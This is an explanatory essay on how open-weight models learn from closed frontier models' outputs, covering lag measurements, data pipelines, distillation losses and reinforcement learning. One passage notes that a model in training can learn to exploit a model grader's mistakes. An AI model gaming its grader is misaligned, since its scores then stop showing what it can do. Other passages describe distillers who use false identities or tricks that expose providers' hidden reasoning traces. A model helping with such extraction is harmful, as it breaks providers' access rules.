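# Distillation from closed frontier models and the catch-up of open-weight models

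## Closed models, open-weight models and the question of who teaches whom

In artificial intelligence, distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely distill their own large models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation became a political issue when OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. Most of the leading models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they trail the best American models by roughly three to eight months, depending on who measures and how. How much distillation narrows this gap matters to anyone who wants to slow or restrict the most capable AI, because it helps determine whether progress on the trailing models would slow too.

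### Closed and open-weight models

A language model consists mainly of its parameters, or weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), sorts models by who can access their weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and users reach the model only through an interface the developer controls, such as a chat app or an API (a connection through which other software sends requests and gets text back). Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model.

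A handful of American companies make the closed frontier models, the most capable closed models of their time. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of the research group Epoch AI's capability ranking in October 2026, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2. The strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, whose download page for the model, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai, publish the weights of their V4 and GLM models.

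American and European companies also release open-weight models, and some Chinese models are closed. Amazon (2026) released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December and ranks it first among American open-weight models on all seven coding benchmarks it reports. Mistral, based in Paris, released the weights of Mistral Large 4 in October. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained the model from scratch in about two months, on 4,000 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres. OpenAI and Google release the weights of some smaller models but keep their best ones closed. Alibaba offers some of its Qwen models only through an API.

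Releasing a model's weights does not make it open source. The standard definition also requires an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that included one. Outsiders can therefore study what such a model does but cannot look up what it learned from, which is one reason arguments about distillation are hard to settle.

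The developer of a closed model keeps control over it and can watch for misuse, ban accounts and withdraw the model. AISI points out that developers who publish the weights give up those options permanently. But users gain privacy, the freedom to adapt the model, and a copy that no provider can change or retire.

### Training, and two meanings of distillation

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, they train the model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), adjusting its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and many facts but mostly continues whatever text it is given.

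Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to answer questions. It uses example questions with good replies, which the model learns to reproduce word by word. Another model can write those replies.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no example replies. The model makes many attempts at a task whose result a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or code that has to pass tests, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Researchers call this training on-policy because the model learns from text it has just produced itself. This stage can make a large difference to the finished model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and differs mainly in its post-training, above all in a much larger amount of reinforcement learning across hundreds of task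 domains.

"Distillation" had a narrow technical meaning before people began using it loosely. In a 2015 paper, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained students to match a teacher's full probabilities. Given the text "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might assign a probability of 0.92 to "Canberra", 0.05 to "Sydney", and the rest to thousands of other tokens. At each position, this soft-label distillation minimizes −Σ p(v) log q(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary, where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. The student therefore also learns that "Sydney" is a more plausible wrong answer than "banana". A student trained only on the teacher's text minimizes just −log q("Canberra") at that position.

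Soft-label distillation from closed models is impossible because their APIs do not return the full probabilities, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter essay by someone who works on open models at the research institute Ai2. People now use "distillation" to mean collecting a stronger model's answers and training on them, usually by SFT. The essay prefers the term "synthetic data" for this.

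The loose sense of distillation has no clear boundary. A second essay, Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, gives the example of a developer who uses a GPT model to produce training examples for a small model that converts PDFs to clean text, runs the small model over a mass of documents, and then trains a third model from scratch on the result. It is unclear whether the third model counts as a distillation of GPT. Some writers also call it distillation when the stronger model only grades the weaker one's work. Any claim about how much a company distils therefore depends on which of these practices the person making it includes.

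American companies also distill from Chinese models and from each other. Nvidia's recent Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models, according to Interconnects. When Elon Musk was asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he answered "Partly." Closed providers generally forbid customers to use their outputs to build competing models, but for years they largely didn't enforce this rule.

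The accusers use the terms "adversarial distillation" and "distillation attacks" for distillation through access that the provider has forbidden. This can involve false identities, or tricks that expose a model's reasoning trace, the step-by-step working it writes before its answer, which closed providers mostly hide or summarise. Interconnects objects to these terms because distillation is a routine technique and the actual offence is breaking access rules. The objection to the wording seems right, though it leaves open how much the forbidden access helps.

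### How far behind the followers are

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. Measuring it requires a common scale. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) explains the method, which comes from the theory of exams. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D, which is the capability needed to score 50%, and a slope s, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is σ(s(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A statistical fit finds the values of C, D and s that best reproduce all the observed scores at once, so models can be compared even if they were not all tested on the same benchmarks.

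Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on this scale by an average of four months and 8 points between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Eight points is about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which were released eight months apart. For each day in the period, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag in months is the average of those daily gaps.

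The measured lag depends on what counts as "not significantly better" in that definition. Epoch AI recomputed the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so on the scores alone Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But their error ranges overlap heavily, so the two can count as level under the 5% rule, which shortens the lag. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

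The four-month estimate probably also understates the gap because it relies on public tests. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but about eight months behind on a partly unpublished suite run by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It scored 90% against GPT-5.5's 96% on GPQA-Diamond, a well-known public science test, but 44% against 78% on an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages. Amazon's figures for Ergo show the same pattern. Ergo beats Claude Opus 5.5 by 74 to 71 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, but loses to it by 65 to 85 on tasks that Amazon kept out of training.

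An outdated benchmark can also hide a gap. On the four-test composite that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, uses for the early chatbot years, DeepSeek V3 had nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o by December 2024, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. But that same month OpenAI released the full version of o1, its first reasoning model, which scores almost ten points higher than DeepSeek V3 on the ECI.

More recent readings show no single clear trend. According to Mozilla, the gap was five ECI points on 1 September 2026, and the lag was about 4.4 months, estimated from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures and uses a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was at a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, and Ergo was at one reached 177 days earlier. The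 Kimi figure had been 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November. Between releases the lag grows by a day each day, so a single reading depends as much on the release calendar as on capability.

Open-weight models appear to be further behind in some fields. In mid-2026, AISI put their lag in hacking skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later results, including a September lag of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly and an October lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

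The gap between Chinese and American models can be confused with the gap between open and closed models. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Open models trailed closed ones by less over much the same years, about three months, and some of the open-weight models that kept that gap short, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, were American.

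### Looking back and looking forward

All of these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. scaling01 distinguishes this backward gap from the forward gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same rate. If the leader is G points ahead and gains a points a year while the follower gains b, the backward gap is G/a years and the forward gap is G/b. For an 8-point gap, scaling01's estimates of 18.1 points a year for Anthropic (excluding its restricted Mythos Preview) and 13.8 for Moonshot give a backward gap of about five months and a forward gap of about seven.

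The difference was larger for an actual model. Looking back, Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. For the forward gap, scaling01 used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to selected organisations in April, as the target and estimated its score at 161. scaling01 projected that a Chinese equivalent would arrive 8.6 months after Mythos Preview if Moonshot's trend continued, or 11 months after if the trend for Chinese models as a whole continued.

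Later releases allow a rough check of the forecast. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out about seven months after Mythos Preview, scores well above Claude Fable 5 on the index that Raschka uses, and scaling01 places Fable 5 only a point below Mythos Preview. So Moonshot may have reached that level sooner than forecast. However, that index may not be a reliable measure of the gap, because Kimi K3 also appeared less far behind on it, at 95 days at release, than on the ECI.

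### Two predictions

The forward gap is the relevant one for a slowdown. If the leading companies stopped at today's level, they would stay ahead for as long as the followers needed to reach it. We cannot infer that time from past trends, because the followers' speed may depend on the leaders.

If followers learn from the frontier, a slower frontier should slow them too. They would catch up with the last model available to learn from and then have to make progress on their own. Cutting off their access to frontier outputs would force them to do so sooner. Distillation is only one way of learning from a leader, however. scaling01 also mentions the advantage of coming second, when someone else has already shown which direction works. A fast follower, a developer that reaches a capability soon after the leader, can benefit from this without training on any of the leader's outputs.

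If the followers progress mostly on their own, restrictions slow only the companies subject to them. Customers who cannot get the best closed model use the best one available to them, and revenue, engineers and investment move with them. This displaced demand would give the followers the means to speed up and eventually take the lead.

Both can be partly true. A company might lose its best source of coding examples and, in the same month, gain the customers of the model that supplied them. The effects may also come at different times. The investor Kevin Xu, as reported by Interconnects, argues that companies that rely on distillation never learn the techniques needed to take the lead. Cutting them off would therefore widen the American lead for a while, but might make them stronger competitors in the long run. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the followers' progress comes from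 their teacher models, and how fast they could replace those models.

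## How a closed model's answers become training data

To train a student model on another model's answers, developers choose prompts, collect the answers, filter them, and fine-tune the student on what is left. None of this requires the teacher's weights. Companies rarely publish how they use a rival's model, so most of what outsiders know about these steps comes from academic projects and from developers who distil their own models.

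### From prompts to a trained student

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which choices matter when building training data, varying one step at a time. For each variant, they built 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them, and averaged its scores on eight tests of maths, coding and science.

The choice of questions made a large difference. Among 27 sources of coding questions, the best produced a student that scored 17 points higher than the worst. Variety didn't help, since a mixture of the two best sources scored 41.3 and a mixture of sixteen scored 36.4. Guha and colleagues then used small OpenAI models to narrow the pool. For coding they kept the questions these models rated hardest, and for maths and science the ones that drew the longest answers. This scored four to six points higher on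 maths and coding than keeping questions at random. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that getting the prompts is now often the hardest part.

Collecting the answers mostly involves running a script. For *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning affects reasoning, researchers sent OpenAI's closed GPT-5-mini 2,674 questions with the correct answers and asked for the reasoning steps in a fixed format. The first attempt produced 1,915 usable replies and a retry produced another 493. The researchers kept the remaining 266 questions without any reasoning. Developers can also ask the same question many times. Guha and colleagues found that sixteen answers to each question trained a student model about as well as the same total number of answers spread over more questions, so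 developers can build a large training set from a limited number of good questions.

Developers then filter the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model of the same name, describes sampling several answers to each reasoning question and keeping only the correct ones. DeepSeek also threw out reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read.

Checking a teacher model's answers before training on them seems to matter less than one would expect. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) compared two filters on a test about dates. One kept every example with the right final answer, and the other kept only those whose reasoning a person had approved. Student models trained with the looser filter did better by 5 to 11%, apparently because it left more examples to learn from. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers at a time and tried several ways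 of picking the best half. On maths, models trained on a random half scored 41.6, while those trained on a half that a GPT model had verified scored 40.0. Perhaps wrong answers to hard problems still contain many sound steps, and strict filters discard too many hard problems. If the result holds outside maths, coding and science, developers can also train on a teacher's answers in fields where they can't check them.

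The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. Students trained on answers from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, scored about two points higher than those trained on DeepSeek-R1's, although R1 beat QwQ-32B by 9 points on one coding test and by 23 points on a set of science and maths problems. Students trained on answers from Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus did much worse than either group. According to Lambert, the leading open projects have found it very hard to switch to the strongest models as teachers. A follower that loses access to the newest closed model may therefore lose less than the model's benchmark scores suggest.

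### The loss when the teacher's probabilities are available

Fine-tuning adjusts the student's weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's outputs. The choice of loss depends on how much of those outputs the developer can see.

Soft-label distillation uses the teacher's probability for every possible output. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, start from the last layer of a network, which computes a raw score zᵢ, called a logit, for each possible output i. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

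qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The sum runs over all possible outputs j, so the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The earlier probabilities of 0.92 for "Canberra" and 0.05 for "Sydney" are in a ratio of about 18 to 1. At T = 2 the ratio falls to about 4 to 1, because dividing the logits by 2 takes the square root of every ratio.

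Raising the temperature makes unlikely outputs count for more in training. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 to which the teacher model assigns a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7. For another 2, it may be the other way round. These ratios show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but at a temperature of 1, such small probabilities have almost no effect on the loss.

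Written as one formula, the full loss is:

L = −T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ − λ log q꜀

In the first term, pᵢ is the teacher's probability for output i and qᵢ is the student's, both at the same raised temperature. The second term applies when the developer knows the correct output, c. In that term, q꜀ is the student's probability for c at T = 1, and λ sets how much the term counts. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when the second term counted for much less than the first. Raising the temperature shrinks the first term's influence on the student's weights, and the factor T² compensates for this. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

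Their experiments on handwritten digits show how much these probabilities can transfer. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the researchers also trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities at T = 20, it made 74. In another run, they removed every 3 from the examples used for distillation. After they adjusted one number, the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to other digits.

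### The loss when only text is available

With a normal API, the provider's computers calculate a probability for every token in the vocabulary but pick one token and send only that. The student then has to learn from a simpler loss:

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and q is the probability the student assigns to that token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. This is the ordinary SFT loss, summed over the whole answer.

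If the provider picks each token at random according to the teacher's probabilities, the average of −log q(yₜ) over many answers approaches the soft-label loss at T = 1. Text is therefore a noisy sample of the soft labels. "Sydney" would appear in about one answer in twenty, and the student would gradually learn that it is a plausible mistake. But the student would almost never see the one-in-a-million alternatives that Hinton and colleagues found so informative. A follower without access to the probabilities can still distil, but needs more data to get the same information.

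Companies still use soft labels to distill one of their own models into another. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), DeepSeek made V4 by training a separate specialist for each field with reinforcement learning, then merging the specialists into one student by on-policy distillation. In this method, the student writes an answer and the specialists score every token. Alibaba's Qwen team reports that a similar method used about a tenth as many GPU hours as reinforcement learning and gave better results. Nobody can do this with a rival's closed model, because the method requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote.

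### Four uses of a teacher

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper by the Washington think tank CNAS, lists four uses for a teacher model: writing new training examples, supplying reasoning traces, cleaning data, and grading the student's attempts. DeepSeek reports using its own models as teachers in all four ways when it made R1. One of them was DeepSeek-V3, its earlier general-purpose model.

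| Use of the teacher | Stage it feeds | Example from the making of R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing new examples | Pre-training and SFT | DeepSeek-V3's data pipeline supplied much of a set of about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks |
| Supplying reasoning traces | Pre-training and SFT | An unfinished version of R1 wrote about 600,000 worked solutions |
| Cleaning data | Pre-training and SFT | DeepSeek-V3 tidied early traces and translated those that mixed languages |
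| Grading attempts | Reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 compared 66,000 pairs of answers, and DeepSeek used the verdicts to train a model that scored helpfulness |

Lambert thinks reasoning traces matter most. Developers use them in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or in "mid-training" just before it, to give the student model its first examples of how to reason in a new field. But he describes this as the start of a long process, since the developer still has to generate and filter more data and then do extensive reinforcement learning.

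Lambert considers grading much less important, because model graders are unreliable and a follower could not afford to use the strongest closed models this way. DeepSeek's experience supports both points. R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor of R1 that learned by reinforcement learning alone, trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each. A closed model would have had to grade about 5.3 million attempts, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. DeepSeek graded reasoning tasks with fixed rules rather than a model, because a model in training can learn to exploit a model grader's mistakes. In R1's final round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used its helpfulness grader only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

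This could change as tasks get harder to check. CNAS gives the example of converting a codebase to another programming language while preserving every feature. Fixed tests might miss a broken feature that a strong model would detect, so a strong model would be more useful as a grader there than on a maths problem with a known answer.

Data cleaning is probably the task for which a closed model is easiest to replace, because many models can do it, even if one is usually best. Interconnects describes most distillation as fairly benign work of this kind, in which a developer uses many tokens processing existing material to get a few good tokens.

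### Why traces carry more than final answers

One of the training examples that DeepSeek published is a competition problem about finding the only positive whole number n for which the minimum of a certain sum is also a whole number. The answer is 12. A student model trained on the answer alone learns to make "12" more likely after this question, which helps little with any other question.

The method in the trace is to show that the smallest value of the sum is √(n⁴ + 289), set this equal to a whole number m, and rearrange the equation to (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289. Since 289 is 17², the only possible pairs of factors are 17 × 17, which would make n zero, and 1 × 289, which gives m = 145 and n = 12. The trace also includes a check of the earlier steps, made because the formula looks suspiciously simple, and ends by putting 12 back into the formula.

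Each of these steps is far easier to predict from the one before it than the final answer is from the question. The steps also give the student much more to learn from. DeepSeek's maths examples average about 6,100 tokens, so the text-only loss has thousands of terms instead of the one or two that a bare answer would provide. A student trained on traces also writes its own, so it does more computation before it answers.

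Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, tested how much the traces add. They trained some students on the traces and actions of an open teacher, DeepSeek V3.1, and others on its actions alone. In a simulated online shop, where the model uses software tools to help customers, a Llama-based student that had failed every task before training scored 15.2% with traces and 0.7% without. Of two small Qwen3 models, the 4-billion-parameter one did slightly better without traces and the 8-billion one slightly better with them. After further reinforcement learning, both did better with traces. The smaller model scored 23.3% with them and 17.6% without, and the larger scored 29.1% with them and 23.5% without. These are averages of three runs that varied a good deal, so I would trust the Llama result more than the Qwen ones.

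Closed providers mostly hide their models' reasoning traces, so followers have a reason to look for substitutes. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* used short explanations from GPT-5-mini, which was given each answer and described how to reach it, rather than the reasoning it would have used to find the answer itself. Penaloza and colleagues instead showed their model the teacher's actions as a hint during reinforcement learning and let it work out its own reasoning, while also training it to manage without the hint. With this method, the larger Qwen model reached 31.1% in the shop, slightly more than with traces and reinforcement learning. But Lambert says that answers without traces are very hard to train on, and that distillers get the real traces by using the API in ways the provider did not intend.

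### A published example: DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen

DeepSeek also used R1's training examples to teach much smaller models, and it published the method and results. The dataset has 804,745 examples with an average length of 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens. Three quarters of the examples are maths and coding problems. An unfinished version of R1 generated most of the reasoning, and DeepSeek trained the final version on the same dataset before a last round of reinforcement learning. Creating the data took about 5,000 GPU hours, which DeepSeek prices at $10,000.

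DeepSeek then fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 models with two or three passes through this dataset and no reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's paper describes plain supervised fine-tuning on text, although Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes it as distillation with access to the teacher's probabilities. Anyone could do the same with a closed model's answers if those answers included the reasoning traces.

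The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on AIME 2024 (a hard American school maths competition), MATH-500 (a set of somewhat easier competition problems) and GPQA Diamond. Parameter counts are in billions.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen student | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
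| Qwen student | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

The 32-billion-parameter student scores within about seven points of its teacher on AIME and within about nine on GPQA, though the teacher has twenty times as many parameters. The smallest student beats OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME by 28.9 to 9.3 but loses to it on GPQA by 33.8 to 49.9, so it learned a way to work through maths problems but did not become a better model overall.

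Comparing R1's students with similar models that did not learn from R1 shows how much the teacher added. *ScaleDiff* (2025) tested the 7-billion-parameter student against Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had trained from the same base model with its own methods. The student scored 53.0 on AIME 2024 and Alibaba's model scored 11.3. On MATH-500, they scored 93.7 and 82.7. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.7 on AIME 2024, compared with 12.0 for Alibaba's model of that size. Memorisation of test questions cannot explain all of the gain, because the 7-billion-parameter student also led by 41.7 to 11.3 in *ScaleDiff*'s tests on the 2025 AIME, which took place after DeepSeek had released the students.

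DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning without a teacher on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After more than 10,000 steps, the model scored 47.0 on AIME 2024, against 72.6 for the student trained on R1's data. So for a model of this size, at that time, imitation worked better and took less compute.

### From exchanges to tokens

Accusations of distillation usually cite a number of exchanges, each consisting of a prompt and a reply, while researchers measure training data in tokens. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges between its Claude models and three Chinese companies that it accuses of distillation. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives a total of 160 to 400 billion tokens, and rounds this to 150 to 400 billion.

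The Claude exchanges are a lot of data for post-training. Ai2's open model Olmo 3 was trained to reason partly on an SFT dataset of about 20 billion tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the model's SFT data include synthetic examples with long traces. The Claude exchanges would be 8 to 20 times the size of that 20-billion-token dataset and 37 to 93 times the size of R1's. According to Interconnects, it would be reasonable to make a dataset like Olmo 3's ten times larger, so a company could plausibly use this many tokens. For pre-training, the quantity is small. *OLMoTrace* (2025) puts the pre-training data of an earlier Ai2 model, OLMo 2, at about 4.6 trillion tokens and its post-training data at 1.6 billion.

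A third of the Claude tokens would be 53 to 133 billion, or 12 to 31 times the 4.3 billion in R1's SFT dataset. CNAS writes that even this share would exceed the dataset "by orders of magnitude", but the difference is closer to one order of magnitude, and it would be smaller still with the higher figure CNAS uses for R1, 6.4 billion. The tokens were also far from equally split. Anthropic attributes about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, or 130 to 325 billion tokens at the same number of tokens per exchange, but only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, less than it had generated with its own models for R1.

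The assumed length of an exchange is the weakest part of the calculation. If the exchanges were as long as R1's average training example, the total would be about 86 billion tokens. It could be lower still, because in agentic coding one exchange may be a single short step, such as opening a file. Lambert puts typical SFT datasets at around a million prompts, but the 16 million exchanges aren't directly comparable, because a coding task may take dozens of them. Not all of the tokens would have become training text either. When a company uses Claude to grade answers or clean data, it is mostly paying for verdicts or corrections, and the student model never trains on the rest.

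## What distillation cannot transfer and what followers can use instead

Training on a stronger model's answers transfers some abilities much better than others. Reinforcement learning, now a large part of post-training, can't use those answers directly. Followers who lose access to a closed model can use substitutes, but most are slower or more expensive.

### The "false promise" of imitation

After ChatGPT appeared, many developers hoped to copy it cheaply by fine-tuning small open models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) tested this with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of training data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Human raters judged about 70% of the fine-tuned models' outputs to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding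 and academic subjects, the fine-tuned models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, orderly style, and raters without expert knowledge missed the errors.

Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers resembling those in one test of factual knowledge, and a student model trained on them came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. Starting from a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data. The researchers concluded that open developers should build better base models, because imitating all of ChatGPT's abilities would take a dataset closer in size to those used for pre-training.

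Later successes with reasoning traces mostly fit these findings. DeepSeek taught small Qwen models with a dataset almost 30 times as large as the largest one in the 2023 experiments, and it consisted mostly of maths and coding problems. The Qwen models were also much better starting points than any open model in early 2023. Even with these advantages, the smallest student lost to GPT-4o on science questions that require a lot of knowledge, although it beat GPT-4o at competition maths. A student can apply the method shown in a trace to new problems, but the answer to a factual question teaches it little beyond that fact. Followers still have to get most of their models' knowledge from pre-training.

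### The capacity gap

A stronger teacher can also make a worse student, an effect called the capacity gap. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, measured this effect in models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. The students learned from the teacher's full probabilities during pre-training, and the researchers scored each model by its loss in predicting ordinary text, where lower is better. When they gave the same student better and better teachers, its loss fell at first and then rose.

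They fitted this curve with a formula:

L_S = L_T + m · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

m = L_T^(−c₀) · (1 + (L_T / (d₁L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

L_S is the student's loss and L_T the teacher's. N is the number of parameters in the student, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and L₀ is the loss the student would reach on the same amount of text without a teacher. The other letters are positive constants.

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have the teacher's loss, L_T. The second term is the extra loss from copying imperfectly. It shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more data, but the factor m grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher's predictions are harder to match. Improving the teacher therefore lowers L_T but raises the second term. Past a certain point, the second term rises by more than L_T falls, and the student gets worse.

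The best teacher for distillation depends on the student. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) put the best teacher at about two and a half times the student's size. Busbridge and colleagues at Apple found that the teacher's size matters only through its effect on the teacher's loss, and that larger students can use better teachers. This should favour the leading followers, whose models are large. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, which is over 200 times as many as the largest model in Apple's experiments. Extrapolating that far is risky, but the capacity gap between teacher and student is probably a smaller obstacle for Moonshot than for someone building a model to run on a phone.

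Apple's experiments also show that, with enough data and computing power, a student that learns from ordinary text catches up with one that learns from a teacher. Training a teacher just to make one student is wasteful, so distillation is mainly worthwhile when the teacher already exists. This is the case for a follower, because another company has paid to train the teacher.

Reasoning traces produce a similar gap in small models. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned students on solutions to 7,500 maths problems. They compared long traces from a reasoning model with short solutions from an ordinary model of the same size. They also compared solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with those from a 3-billion-parameter one. The scores are averages over five maths tests.

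| Qwen2.5 student (billions of parameters) | Long traces | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Training on long traces hurt student models of up to 3 billion parameters but helped larger ones, with a gain of almost 14 points for the 32-billion-parameter student. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9 when trained on a mixture of one part long traces to four parts short solutions, which worked better than either alone.

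Size only partly explains why small models have trouble learning from long reasoning traces. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student learned a great deal from R1's long traces, but it had about 800,000 examples and started from a Qwen model that Alibaba had specialised in maths. Li and colleagues also found that small models specialised in maths had less trouble with long traces than general models of the same size, and they suspect that small general models lack the background knowledge to follow the traces.

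Some traces are too long to be good training data. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports fine-tuning a student on 690 traces from a 27-billion-parameter teacher running at its highest effort setting. The traces had a median of 89,000 tokens of thinking, and halfway through the data, only 17% of the student's solutions compiled. Running the teacher at medium effort cut its median thinking on training problems from 82,000 tokens to 16,000, with no significant change in its score in a small pilot. A developer who uses the most powerful model at its highest effort setting may therefore pay more for worse training data.

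### Why reinforcement learning needs the student's own attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually comes after this imitation stage. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes 16 answers to each question, and a program gives each answer a reward rᵢ. GRPO turns the reward into an "advantage", which measures how much better the answer is than the rest of its group:

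Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

A closed model's answers can't replace these attempts, because the student's wrong answers show which of its own habits lead to failure, and a stronger model makes different mistakes. GRPO also weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the student's current parameters to its probability under the parameters that produced it. For an answer written by Claude, the second probability would be Claude's, which Anthropic's API doesn't return. A developer can still fine-tune on Claude's answers, but that only trains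 the student to imitate them.

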